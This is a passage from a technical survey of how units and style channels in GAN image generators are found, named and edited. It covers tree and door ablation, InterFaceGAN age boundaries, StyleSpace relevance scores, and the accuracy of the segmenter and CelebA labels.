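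Even a successful removal doesn't show that the 20 units are the only cause. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested whether such sets are unique in three small language models. The models answered two-step riddles, such as naming the villain who opposes the main character of *The Lion King*. Replacing the values of 12 selected neurons with their values from the first-step question usually changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba", while replacing the values of 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then measured all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 riddles where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. A generator might likewise have several sets of units that can each remove or add the same object, and a search that returns one set will not reveal the others.

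Ablating more units should have different effects under the rival explanations for the chairs. If the representation of chairs is spread over many units, ablating 60 units should remove far more chairs than ablating 20. If the later layers draw chairs in any conference room regardless of what the chair units do, the chairs should remain until the room is no longer recognizable.

### Doors on buildings and in the sky

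Switching units on gives more surprising results than switching them off. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues set each of 20 door units in the church generator to a fixed value at a single position in layer4. If that position is on a building, a door appears whose size, orientation, material and style suit the surrounding wall. If a door is already there, it may grow instead. The same 20 values produce different doors in different places, so the units cannot be storing a fixed picture of a door.

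Switching on door units in the sky or on a tree usually produces nothing. In 2020, Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment with units selected by IoU, setting each unit to the level it exceeds at only 1% of positions. They tried every position in 10,000 images, for a total of 640,000 insertions. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never on trees or in the sky.

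Bau and colleagues followed the change through the later layers to find where the inserted door disappears. They divided the change in each feature map by that map's average size, so that layers with large values would not dominate. The small change at layer4 grows from layer to layer and peaks at layer12. By layer14, its effect is larger near buildings than near trees and sky. The trace distinguishes insertions that visibly change the image from those that don't, but it doesn't show which units are responsible. Bau and colleagues do not determine how the generator suppresses the signal.

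They conclude that the generator has learned a structure that prevents nonsensical output, such as a door in the sky. The same data also fit a weaker explanation. The next layer takes all 512 units as input together, so the door units may produce a door only in combination with units that are active at walls. A door would then fail to appear in the sky because those other units are inactive there, even if training never penalised such doors. Switching on door units and building units together in an empty sky would help to decide between the two explanations.

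### Are the forced values realistic?

An intervention shows how a network behaves with values the experimenter set. If those values never occur in normal operation, the result may reveal little about how the generator produces trees without intervention. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) raised this concern about generators in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, at about the time *GAN Dissection* appeared. They note that a large forced value can saturate later units and produce an artefact.

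Setting a unit to zero is also questionable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that nothing about a network gives a reason to regard zero as neutral, and Mueller considers it unprincipled unless zero is the component's default. In Progressive GAN, zero isn't even the lowest value a unit can take, because the function at the end of each layer shrinks negative numbers but keeps them negative. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares zero with several alternatives, including a component's average value, its value on another input, and a constant optimised for the purpose.

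The choice of replacement value can reverse a conclusion. In another experiment, Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standards, the 12 neurons were important to the answer. But replacing their values with those from *other* capital-city questions had almost no effect. The neurons had nearly the same values for every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant that the model relied on. There was no sign that they carried information about a particular city.

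As a control, *GAN Dissection* ablated 20 random units and found that image quality did not change. This makes it unlikely that setting units to zero damages the image by itself, but Yavuz's neurons passed the same kind of control. A tree unit could in principle have a large constant value plus a small increase at trees. Its IoU would be high because thresholding keeps only the increase, but ablation would remove the constant as well. The better control is to set the tree units to the values they have in a church picture without trees. Neither of the two main dissection papers reports this control.

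Besserve and colleagues intervened by generating two images and replacing the values of a group of channels in the first with those from the second. In BEGAN, a face generator, the channels fell into three groups, and exchanging one group transferred the hair from one face to another with only a mild loss of image quality. In BigGAN, a larger generator that covers many kinds of object, exchanges between a koala and a teddy bear produced pictures such as a teddy bear in a tree. In both networks, they had to exchange channels in two successive layers to get clear effects, which is a further hint that a single layer doesn't always control a feature on its own.

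Borrowed values reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometrical reason. Suppose the normal states of two units fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Each value is normal, but the combination never occurs, as when a door is inserted in the sky.

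Such states do no harm if the difference doesn't affect the later layers, but they mislead if they activate a pathway that is inactive in normal use. Grant and colleagues construct a tiny network in which an intervention produces the expected answer only by activating a unit that no natural example of that answer activates. An experimenter who saw only the output would count this as confirmation. The equivalent in a generator would be a tree that disappears through a mechanism the generator never uses when it makes treeless churches without intervention. One way to check would be to compare the later layers' activity in the altered images and the naturally treeless ones.

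### Units that cause visible defects

Some generated images contain flaws, such as smears or impossible textures, and Bau and colleagues asked whether particular units cause them. A person looked at the ten images, out of 1,000, that most strongly activated each of the 512 units in layer4, and flagged the units whose images had obvious flaws. Finding 20 such units took about ten minutes.

They then ablated all 20 and measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images in the feature space of an image classifier; lower is better. FID fell from 43.16 to 27.14, while ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters judged the altered image more realistic than the original 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for random units. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short version of the same work,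 reports different figures without explanation. There, FID fell from 52.87 to 32.11, and raters preferred the altered image 79.0% of the time. The relative improvement in FID is similar in both versions.

This result has one advantage over the tree experiment because people judged the outcome without a segmenter. But the FID test used 10,000 images that strongly activated the artefact units. The gain therefore applies to the generator's bad images and is little evidence of how its average image would change.

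Bau and colleagues also tried to find the units automatically. For each unit, they took the 10,000 images out of 200,000 that activated it most and computed the FID of that set. The 20 units with the worst scores included 10 of the 20 that people had flagged, whereas 20 units chosen at random would include fewer than one on average.

The automatic score did not transfer well to faces. Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, compared it with their own method on three Progressive GANs. They labelled 2,000 images as normal or flawed and trained a classifier on them. For each image classified as flawed, they used a heatmap of the regions that led to that classification as a mask. They then chose the units whose active areas overlapped most with these masks as candidates for ablation. The table gives the FID of 1,000 flawed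 images from each generator after different corrections.

| Correction | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Ablate random units | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Ablate units with the worst automatic score | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Ablate units that overlap with flaws | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Scale such units down in several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
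| For comparison: unflawed images | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

For faces, ablating the units chosen by the automatic score did worse than ablating random units, and both did worse than leaving the images alone. The method in the fifth row reduces a fifth of the units in each layer up to the sixth instead of zeroing them, and it did best on all three. Even so, raters relabelled only about half of the corrected images as normal.

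Tousi and colleagues also found redundancy. Several units contributed to each type of flaw, and the 20 top-ranked units did not include all those behind one faulty church texture. Ablating 15 units that they had picked by hand for that texture removed it. Ablating more units did not solve the problem. In one picture, it shrank a stain in the corner but also degraded the trees and the church. On faces, the correction sometimes removed glasses along with the flaw in the background.

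These follow-ups also applied the method to newer GANs. In StyleGAN2 the convolution weights change with every image, so it is hard to make one fixed list of faulty units. Tousi and colleagues therefore scored the units separately for each image. StyleGAN2's FID improved from 117.91 to 113.08, and that of U-net GAN, another recent design, improved from 145.15 to 143.85. With only 100 images per generator, differences of this size are weak evidence.

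In *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units* (2021), Jeong, Han and Choi used no labels. They looked for units that are strongly active at a given latent code but fall off quickly as the code changes, a pattern they had noticed in flawed regions. They scaled down 100 such units and measured a realism score, which rises as an image gets closer to real images in a classifier's feature space. In StyleGAN2, the score of faces suspected of being flawed rose from 1.069 to 1.097, compared with 1.075 for random faces. The score also rose for cars and cats, but barely changed for horses. In Progressive GAN it fell from 1.017 to 1.002 for bedrooms and from 1.012 to 1.000 for churches. Jeong and colleagues suspect that images with severe flaws need a more sophisticated repair than ablation.

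## Finding the channels that control an attribute from labelled examples

A segmenter can outline objects such as trees and doors, but an outline can't identify every attribute. Old age changes the skin, the hair and the shape of the face all at once, and grey hair has the same outline as brown hair. For such attributes, researchers start from whole images that show the attribute and look for what their latent codes or style channels have in common.

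### A boundary between young and old faces

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) assumed in *InterFaceGAN* that a flat boundary separates the latent codes that produce an attribute from those that don't. This boundary would be a straight line if each code had two numbers, but with 512 it is a hyperplane. Its normal, a vector $n$ of length 1 at right angles to it, gives its orientation.

To find the age boundary, they selected the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring of their 500,000 faces. This left out ambiguous cases, such as middle-aged people, on which the classifier is unreliable. They then fitted a linear support vector machine to the codes of a random 70% of the selected faces. This method puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest codes on either side.

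The signed distance of a code from the boundary is $n^\top z$, and the model assumes that the attribute's score rises in proportion to it:

$$f(G(z)) = \lambda\, n^\top z \qquad\qquad z_{\text{edit}} = z + \alpha n$$

Adding a positive multiple of the age normal should therefore make the face older, and adding a negative multiple should make it younger. The constant $\lambda$ is the rate at which the score changes with the multiple.

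*Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, the first version of this work, reports how well such boundaries fit a Progressive GAN for five attributes. The boundaries agreed with the classifier on 95.6% to 100% of the extreme faces held out from the fitting. On the other 480,000 faces, agreement ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for the direction of the head. Some of the disagreement must come from the classifier's own mistakes on ambiguous faces. The figure for glasses, 80.1%, is hard to judge because glasses were rare in the training photographs, so a rule that always predicted "no glasses" might do as well.

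Edits work only over a limited distance. Beyond about 5 units from the boundary, the edited face no longer looked like the same person. For a random code, $n^\top z$ follows a standard normal distribution, so fewer than one code in a million lies that far out. Such edits force unrealistic values on the latent code, the same problem as forcing them on a layer.

### Subtracting what two attributes share

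Making a face older in the Progressive GAN also tended to make it more male. The normals for age and gender had a cosine of 0.49, where 0 means two directions are at right angles and 1 means they are the same. Age and gender had a correlation of 0.42 across the generated faces and were also correlated in the training photographs, so the entanglement seems to come from the data.

Shen and colleagues reduce it with what they call conditional manipulation. To change attribute 1 while holding attribute 2 fixed, they subtract from the first normal the part that lies along the second:

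$$n_1' = n_1 - (n_1^\top n_2)\, n_2$$

Changing age while holding gender fixed means subtracting 0.49 times the gender normal from the age normal, then rescaling the result to length 1. A step in this new direction moves the code 0.87 times as far from the age boundary ($\sqrt{1 - 0.49^2}$) as an equal step along the original age normal, and leaves its distance from the gender boundary unchanged. Holding several attributes fixed means taking the normal of the attribute being edited and subtracting its projection onto the space spanned by the normals of the fixed attributes.

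The subtraction keeps only the code's distance from a fitted boundary constant, so anything the boundary doesn't capture can still change. In one example, Shen and colleagues changed a face's gender while holding glasses and age fixed, and the hair blended into the background.

In StyleGAN's intermediate space, W, the subtraction has almost no effect because nearly all the normals are already at right angles. Yet making a face older still tends to add glasses. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* attributes this to the generator having learned a kind of ageing that includes glasses, whose direction happens to be at right angles to the one for glasses alone. A cosine of zero therefore does not prove that two attributes are disentangled. Testing that requires editing images and scoring them again.

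When Shen and colleagues did this for 2,000 faces from the Progressive GAN, the age edit raised the age score by 0.50, the gender score by 0.35 and the glasses score by 0.08. The glasses edit had a much larger effect on age than the age edit had on glasses. The linear model allows for this asymmetry because each attribute has its own $\lambda$, but a cosine can't show it because it is the same whichever attribute is edited.

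StyleGAN supplies a code to every layer, so Shen and colleagues could also apply an edit to a few layers at a time. Their edit for turning the head raised the pose score by 0.51 when they applied it to all 18 layers, by 0.42 for only the first two, and not at all for only the last ten. For smiles, the third to sixth layers mattered most. An attribute that depends on only a few layers may also depend on only a few channels within them.

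### Is StyleSpace a better place to look?

Before searching for such channels, Wu and colleagues measured how well each latent space separates attributes. They used three scores that Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018. To compute them, researchers train models to predict each attribute from the numbers in a latent code, and record how much each number contributes to each prediction.

- **Disentanglement** is high if each number helps to predict only one attribute. A channel that predicts both beards and gender lowers it.
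- **Completeness** is high if each attribute depends on only one number. An attribute that needs five channels lowers it.
- **Informativeness** is the accuracy of the predictions.

The training data were codes for generated faces, labelled by the 40 attribute classifiers. Wu and colleagues kept the 31 attributes that were neither too rare nor too common, and for each one used the highest-scoring 2% and lowest-scoring 2% of faces. The maximum for each score is 1.

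| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z, the random vector | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W, the intermediate code | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S, the style channels | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The generator computes the style channels from the intermediate code with a linear formula, so they can't contain more information than the code does. The two spaces therefore have almost the same informativeness. They differ in how the information is arranged, as in the rotation experiment on AlexNet.

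In a separate comparison, S scored higher than W+, even though W+ has slightly more numbers. S scored 0.63 against 0.54 for disentanglement and 0.81 against 0.64 for completeness. This suggests that S does not outscore W merely because it has almost 18 times as many numbers, and so more chances for one of them to match an attribute. S scored lower in this comparison than in the table, probably because the images were different. Wu and colleagues made them by giving each layer an unrelated code, which produces less natural faces. The scores therefore depend on the images and attributes used as well as on the generator.

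### Matching channels to regions

Wu and colleagues developed two ways to search the style channels. One uses region labels from a segmenter, much as dissection does. Dissection compares the labelled regions with a unit's feature map, which shows where the unit is active. A style channel has no feature map of its own, so Wu and colleagues computed a gradient map, which shows how much each part of the image would change if the channel's value changed slightly.

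They reduced both the gradient map and the segmentation to a grid of 32×32 cells. For each region $M$, such as the hair, they set the threshold on the gradient map so that the resulting mask $G$ covered as many cells as the region. The score is

$$\mathrm{OC} = \frac{|G \cap M|}{|M|^2}$$

Wu and colleagues squared the denominator because it gave a good balance between large and small regions in practice. Squaring also gives unrelated masks the same average score whether the region is an eyebrow or a full head of hair, which isn't true of IoU with a fixed threshold. Two unrelated masks of $m$ cells each, on a grid of 1,024, share $m^2/1024$ cells on average, and dividing by $m^2$ leaves $1/1024$. The highest possible score is $1/m$, so small regions can still score higher than large ones.

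Wu and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 images and noted the region with the highest score for each channel in each image. They called a channel locally active if the same region came first in most images, and at least twice as often as the runner-up. In the face generator, 1,871 (31%) of the 6,048 channels that scale feature maps met this condition, compared with 15% for cars and 8% for bedrooms. More than a third of the face channels acted on clothes and about a fifth on hair. None of the 3,040 channels that act on colour conversion was locally active.

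To see what each channel does within its region, Wu and colleagues changed the channels one at a time. Four of the ear channels gave separate control over features such as the ear's visibility, its shape and the presence of an earring. Across nine regions, they judged 62 of the 90 channels ranked in each region's top ten to be meaningful, but only 41 of the 90 ranked in the next ten. They describe these judgements as subjective, and some of the channels may duplicate one another. If the share keeps falling further down the ranking, many of the 1,871 channels act on a known region but have no clear name.

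### Scoring a channel for an attribute

The other search starts from examples of an attribute, such as portraits of grey-haired people. For each portrait, Wu and colleagues express every style channel as a deviation from its average over all generated faces, in units of its standard deviation there:

$$\delta^e = \frac{s^e - \mu^p}{\sigma^p}$$

Here $s^e$ is the portrait's list of style numbers, and $\mu^p$ and $\sigma^p$ are the mean and standard deviation over the whole population of generated faces. They then take the mean $\mu^e_u$ and the standard deviation $\sigma^e_u$ of this deviation over the examples. The relevance of channel $u$ is

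$$\theta_u = \frac{|\mu^e_u|}{\sigma^e_u}$$

Suppose channel A has a mean deviation of 2.0 among the grey-haired portraits and a spread of 0.5, so its relevance is 4. Channel B has a larger mean deviation of 2.5, but its spread is also 2.5, so its relevance is only 1.

If the values are roughly normally distributed, about 16% of the grey-haired portraits have a value of B below the population average. So a face can have grey hair without a raised B, and B's high mean comes from portraits where it is far above average, perhaps because of the lighting. Channel A, by contrast, is more than one standard deviation above the population average in about 98% of the portraits, as we would expect if it makes hair grey. This is why the consistency of a channel's increase matters more than its average size.

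Consistency also helps to rule out chance when there are few examples. If 6,048 channels had nothing to do with grey hair and varied independently, the highest relevance among them would typically be about 2 with ten examples, 1 with 20 and 0.8 with 30. Channel A would stand out even with ten examples, but with 20, channel B would score no higher than the best of the irrelevant channels. These figures are only a rough guide, because real style channels all come from the same 512 numbers and so aren't independent.

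The score uses the whole population in place of negative examples. This is convenient for an attribute such as blond hair, where a fair set of negatives would have to include every other hair colour.

A channel can rank highly without controlling the attribute. If most grey-haired people in the examples also have wrinkles, a channel that controls wrinkles will rank highly for grey hair too. Wu and colleagues therefore treated the ranking as a list of candidates and changed each channel on it to see what happened to the image.

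### Sixteen attributes with a channel and ten without

For the main test, Wu and colleagues began with the 40 attributes their classifiers recognise. They dropped nine that were poorly represented in the generated images, two that were highly subjective and three that were too common or fell between two extremes. For each of the remaining 26, they scored the channels on 1,000 images strongly positive for that attribute and inspected the top 30 channels by eye, a total of 780 inspections.

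For 16 attributes, at least one channel controlled the attribute by itself. The channel with the highest relevance did so for 14 of them. Gender, lipstick and grey hair had one channel each, glasses had four and bangs had eight, each for a different style. Single-channel edits also had fewer side effects than edits with InterFaceGAN or GANSpace, an unsupervised method.

Some of the 16 matches are imperfect. Wu and colleagues note that the earring channel is entangled with gender. The channel they found for "hat" changes the hat's size. Black hair and blond hair share a channel, which may control how dark the hair is. In that case neither label is quite right, and the label set contained no better one.

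The other ten attributes had no such channel: young, chubby, big nose, big lips, high cheekbones, bags under the eyes, brown hair, straight hair, arched eyebrows and bushy eyebrows. Many of these correlate with something else in the training photographs, as high cheekbones do with smiling. Youth seems to be a combination of attributes. Wu and colleagues found separate channels for wrinkles, glasses and grey hair, but none for age as a whole.

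The method failed on the two eyebrow attributes for a different reason. The search by region had already found one channel for arched eyebrows and another for bushy ones, but the relevance score failed to pick them out. A negative result from this method is therefore weak evidence that no single channel controls an attribute.

### What the small number of examples hides

Wu and colleagues report that 10 to 30 positive examples are enough, compared with the 10,000 positives and 10,000 negatives that Shen and colleagues used. They tested this on three attributes: smiles, grey hair and sideburns. For each attribute, they drew random sets of 10, 20 or 30 positive images and ranked the channels by relevance. They counted a success if the top five included a channel they had already verified. They succeeded more than 92% of the time when they used 20 examples and searched only the channels that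 are locally active in the right region.

Wu and colleagues could recognise a success only by comparing it with channels they had already verified in the main test, which used 1,000 images per attribute and inspection by eye. The classifiers that chose those images had learned from the tags in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and some of those tags are wrong. Restricting the search to a region also requires a segmenter.

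All three attributes were also among the 16 successes, and each had a verified channel ranked first or second. The test therefore measures how reliably a few examples recover a channel that is known to exist. The method would also return a top five for 20 pictures of chubby faces, although no single channel for "chubby" is known. A user could not tell from the ranking whether any of the five controls that attribute, and would have to try them all.

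### Later methods that use few examples

A single channel may also change an attribute only partly. In *Attribute-specific Control Units in StyleGAN for Fine-grained Image Manipulation*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) show a channel that adds an incomplete goatee, because the feature map it scales is active over only part of the area. They therefore edit several channels together. To raise the eyebrows, for example, they subtract the style numbers of a face without raised eyebrows from those of a face with them. The result contains every difference between the two faces, so they keep only the values for channels in one layer that act mainly on the eyebrows and set the rest to zero. They also alter the styles of the previous layer so that the relevant feature maps cover the whole region.

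Three methods were compared on 3,000 faces. The goal was to raise each attribute's classifier score by one standard deviation. The success rate is the share of faces that reached this goal before they stopped looking realistic. Region purity is the share of the squared pixel change that fell inside the intended region.

| Method | Success: bangs | Success: bushy eyebrows | Success: black hair | Purity: bangs | Purity: bushy eyebrows | Purity: black hair |
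|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, in W | 95% | 96% | 93% | 69% | 5% | 52% |
| Wu and colleagues, one channel | 78% | 84% | 58% | 77% | 31% | 78% |
| Wang and colleagues | 97% | 93% | 84% | 91% | 58% | 86% |

A direction in W changes the attribute reliably but also changes much else in the image: only 5% of the change for bushy eyebrows fell on the eyebrows. A single channel is more precise but fails more often. The combination does well on both measures. However, the table doesn't include the version that starts from two images. All three attributes have CelebA tags, and for tagged attributes Wang and colleagues started from a fitted boundary, which needs thousands of examples. They demonstrate the two-image version only with pictures.

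Another approach is to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute only. Parihar, Dhiman and colleagues (2022), in *Everything is There in Latent Space*, cut features such as glasses, hats and smiles out of some portraits with existing masks of facial parts, and pasted them onto others. From about 30 pairs per attribute they kept the ten that looked most natural. An encoder, a network that estimates the latent code for a picture, gave them a difference $d^k$ between the two codes of each pair. They then looked for the direction that best fits all ten:

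$$\hat d = \arg\max_{d} \sum_{k=1}^{10} \langle d^k, d \rangle^2$$

When both vectors have length 1, each term is a squared cosine. Parihar and colleagues found this more robust to odd pairs than averaging the differences. The method reduces the problem of correlated attributes, since the person in a pair doesn't become older or more male when the glasses appear. Old age can't be pasted onto a face, so Parihar and colleagues used a separate ageing network, which had itself learned from an age classifier. Vinod (2025), in *Efficient Few-shot Identity Preserving Attribute Editing for 3D-aware Deep Generative Models*, extended the method to a GAN whose faces can be viewed from different angles. Ten or fewer pairs were enough, but Vinod also needed the masks and an ageing network.

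*Attribute-Specific Manipulation Based on Layer-Wise Channels* (Yan, Zhao and Shen, 2023) ranks channels by a gradient. The method feeds a generated face into an attribute classifier and computes how much the classifier's output would change with a small change in each style channel. It averages this gradient over 20 to 50 positive images and selects the channels with the largest values. This has an advantage over the relevance score, which finds channels that differ in grey-haired faces whether or not they make the hair grey. However, the method needs a classifier, and a channel may rank highly because of a quirk in that classifier.

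Yan and colleagues report that their method gives better results than the relevance score. They divided the change in the intended attribute by the average change in the others. For smiles, the ratio was 8.42 with their channel and 2.46 with the one from StyleSpace, and for gender it was 4.54 and 1.89. These differences are puzzling because both papers list the same top channel for each of these attributes, and editing the same channel should give much the same ratio. Yan and colleagues presumably compared their results with some other channel. They also report that StyleSpace fails to find a channel for glasses, although Wu and colleagues list four, two of which are also in Yan and colleagues' list.

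The agreement between the two lists is more informative than the ratios. The methods select channels on different grounds, yet they have the same first choice for smiles, gender, lipstick and goatees. The evidence is not fully independent, since both rely on classifiers trained on CelebA. *Generative Fields* (2025) reports that edits of pose and expression in StyleGAN2 depend mainly on the same small set of style channels, which also suggests that few channels matter.

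The papers also differ on what counts as controlling an attribute. Yan and colleagues give a single channel for "young", which changes skin wrinkles, though they acknowledge that youth also shows in the hair and eyebrows. Wu and colleagues also found a wrinkle channel but counted "young" among their failures.

A direction that involves many numbers may suit age better. In *Identity-Preserving Aging and De-Aging of Faces in the StyleGAN Latent Space*, Luevano, Korshunov and Marcel (2025) converted photographs of people of known age into W codes and fitted a linear model to predict age in years. This method also uses middle-aged faces, whereas Shen and colleagues discarded the middle 96% of their images. Luevano and colleagues then limited the edit to selected numbers in the code and used two face recognition systems to check how far they could change someone's age before the systems stopped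 recognising the person.

The number of examples is thus only part of what each method needs:

| Method | Examples per attribute | Other sources of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary (Shen and colleagues) | 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative | An attribute classifier, which chooses the examples |
| Relevance score (Wu and colleagues) | 10 to 30 positive | A segmenter, if the search is restricted to a region |
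| Several channels (Wang and colleagues) | As few as one positive and one negative | A segmenter; a fitted boundary for tagged attributes |
| Pasted pairs (Parihar and colleagues) | 10 pairs | Masks of facial parts; an ageing network for age |
| Gradient ranking (Yan and colleagues) | 20 to 50 positive | An attribute classifier |

If a classifier for the attribute already exists, it can automatically label the 20,000 examples used to find a boundary, which takes only computing time. A method that works with 20 examples therefore saves human effort mainly when there is no classifier. The relevance score can still be used in that case, unlike gradient ranking.

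*Motion Transfer-Enhanced StyleGAN for Generating Diverse Macaque Facial Expressions* (2025) describes a StyleGAN2 trained partly on macaque photographs that the researchers animated with movements from short videos. They knew which expression each video showed, so every animated frame had a label. To find channels for opening the mouth, they adapted the relevance score in two ways. They measured deviations from the same kind of face at rest instead of from the population average. They also averaged the relevance over five open-mouthed expressions, such as screaming and yawning, and subtracted the average over seven others, such as blinking. A channel that accompanies only one expression then scores lower than a channel common to all five.

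The average of the top five channels separated open-mouthed expressions from others across 20 test animals, and changing those channels opened and closed the mouth. The evidence is a scatter plot and example images, with no measure of side effects. The search also required negative examples, which Wu and colleagues had not needed, and somebody had to decide which expressions belonged in each group.

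## Checking whether the labels are correct

Nearly all the names in the previous sections come from a segmenter or an attribute classifier trained on photographs that people labelled. An annotator's mistake can therefore end up in the name of a unit, and the segmenter or classifier adds other mistakes.

### From the annotator to the segmenter

Both main dissection papers use a segmenter called UPerNet. In *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018), Xiao, Liu and colleagues trained it on Broden+, which combines five labelled image collections. They merged some material categories, so a unit that drew only concrete would be called "stone". ADE20K, the largest collection, supplied 22,210 of the 57,095 images. A single expert outlined and named the objects in the ADE20K images.

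Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) measured that expert's consistency in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* by having the expert relabel 61 of the images six months later. The two rounds agreed on 82.4% of pixels. Different outlines, different names and objects missed in one round each caused about a third of the disagreement. In one picture, the expert called the same region "snow" the first time and "ground" the second. Naming differences affected 6.0% of pixels on average but only 0.3% in the median image, so a few images account for most of them. Two outside annotators differed from the expert on 58.5% and 75% of pixels, partly because they labelled far fewer objects.

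The segmenter then makes further errors. These are its scores on photographs held out from training:

| Type of label | Mean IoU | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 23.4% | 77.1% |
| Parts | 28.8% | 46.9% |
| Materials | 54.2% | 84.5% |

The two figures for objects differ so much because mean IoU gives each of the 335 object classes equal weight, while pixel accuracy depends mostly on the few classes that fill most of a picture. Common classes score much higher than the mean. When Zhou and colleagues trained UPerNet on only the 150 classes that cover the most pixels, its mean IoU was 41.6%. A similar network scored highest on sky, buildings and roads, and lowest on small things such as trays and glasses.

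### How segmenter errors change a unit's score or name

Dissection compares a unit with the segmenter's mask, not with the object itself. If a unit is on at exactly the pixels that show a lamp, its IoU with "lamp" equals the segmenter's IoU for lamps. If that is 0.234, the perfect unit scores 0.234, and a unit can score higher only by matching some of the segmenter's mistakes. The dining-room unit's IoU of 0.34 for "table" is above the mean for objects, but tables are common and the segmenter probably outlines them better than most things.

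The quantity 1 − IoU obeys the same triangle inequality as ordinary distance, which limits what a score can establish. If a unit scores $s$ against the segmenter, and the segmenter has an IoU of $q$ with the true region, then the unit's IoU with the true region, $u$, satisfies

$$s + q - 1 \;\le\; u \;\le\; 1 - |s - q|$$

For the table unit, $s$ is 0.34, so the lower limit is above zero only if the segmenter's IoU for tables in these images exceeds 0.66. Below that, the score alone doesn't guarantee that the unit overlaps real tables. The unit is still very likely to overlap them, since otherwise its activity would have to coincide with the segmenter's errors.

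Scattered segmentation errors lower a unit's score, but a consistent confusion between two classes can change its label. In a hypothetical kitchen generator, stools cover 1% of pixels and chairs 0.2%. One unit is active on exactly the stool pixels. The segmenter labels 60% of those pixels "chair" and makes no other mistake. The unit's IoU with "stool" is then 0.40. The "chair" mask covers 0.8% of pixels, of which the unit shares 0.6%, so its IoU with "chair" is 0.6/1.2, or 0.50, and dissection labels the unit "chair".

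*GAN Dissection* includes a check on such mistakes, since its human raters looked at the images without relying on the segmenter. In the living-room generator, people mostly agreed on a word for 201 units. Dissection had a confident label for 154 of these, and most raters accepted the label in 149 cases (96%). In 104 cases the label was the same word people had chosen, and most of the others were close in meaning, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". Bau and colleagues attribute the five rejected labels to the fact that people saw only the 20 strongest images. One unit, for example, was active mostly on sofas in those images but mostly on ceilings in the full sample of 1,000.

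This is good evidence that gross naming errors are rare in that generator. But the raters judged only units for which people already agreed on a word. The test left out units that had a confident label but no such agreement, where wrong labels seem most likely.

### When the images are unlike photographs

The segmenter was trained and tested on photographs, so it may do worse on generated images, which can contain smears and half-formed furniture. Bau and colleagues found a clear case when they dissected a WGAN-GP, an older type of GAN, trained on bedrooms. Its images were so distorted that the segmenter labelled parts of them "sky", "ground" and "building", and units received those names.

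They removed the false names by ignoring units whose most strongly activating images had an FID of 55 or higher. This threshold suits their generator, and they note that other generators would need a different one.

The filter works on units rather than labels, so it can also discard a unit that draws beds, but badly. A more serious limitation is that plausible wrong labels are hard to notice. "Sky" was easy to recognise as a mistake because bedrooms don't contain sky, but if the segmenter called a smear on a bed "pillow", the label would look correct. Finding such errors requires outlining objects by hand in a sample of generated images and measuring the segmenter's IoU against those outlines.

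A recent study of classifiers bears on this indirectly. In *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?*, Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman (2026) trained a network to recognise scenes and matched 25 of the 64 neurons in one layer to concepts such as "bathtub" and "desk". They then used diffusion models to make two sets of counterparts to 793 photographs, one from a written list of the objects in each photograph and the other from both the photograph and the list.

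In their most striking result, neurons that were strongly active for a photograph were less active for its generated counterpart in 95.9% of cases with the first set and 92.4% with the second. However, neurons chosen for their high values on one image are likely to have lower values on almost any other. These neurons also became less active when Sen Sarma and colleagues compressed the photographs as JPEG files.

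It is fairer to compare the neurons whose concept appears in the photograph's list of objects, regardless of how active they are. These neurons were less active for the generated image in 65.7% of cases with the first set and 74.0% with the second, and moderate JPEG compression didn't reproduce this difference. So a network trained on photographs can respond more weakly to a generated desk than to a photographed one, although a diffusion model may also leave out or distort the requested desk. The study didn't test segmenters or GANs, and a weaker response may not change a label. The result is therefore a reason to measure the segmenter's accuracy on generated images, but it isn't evidence that the dissection labels are wrong.

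### An audit of the celebrity portraits

Most of the face labels come from CelebA, a collection of 202,599 portraits with 40 yes-or-no attributes. A professional labelling company supplied the attributes, and CelebA's creators published neither the company's instructions nor an estimate of its accuracy. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) tested the labels in three ways.

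Two people first labelled the same 1,000 images independently. They agreed on at least 95% of images for only 12 of the 40 attributes. They disagreed about glasses on three images, all showing glasses pushed up onto the head. For "high cheekbones", they disagreed on 512 images, which is no better than tossing a coin.

Even 95% agreement is weaker evidence that labels are correct when the attribute is rare. About 3% of faces in CelebA are labelled bald, and two people who each labelled a random 3% of the images bald would agree on 94% of all the images.

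The second test used 5,068 pairs of images. Each pair held two copies of the same picture of a face, for example with different brightness. A consistent labeller would give both copies the same attributes. The copies had different labels for "glasses" in 10 pairs and for "pointy nose" in 860.

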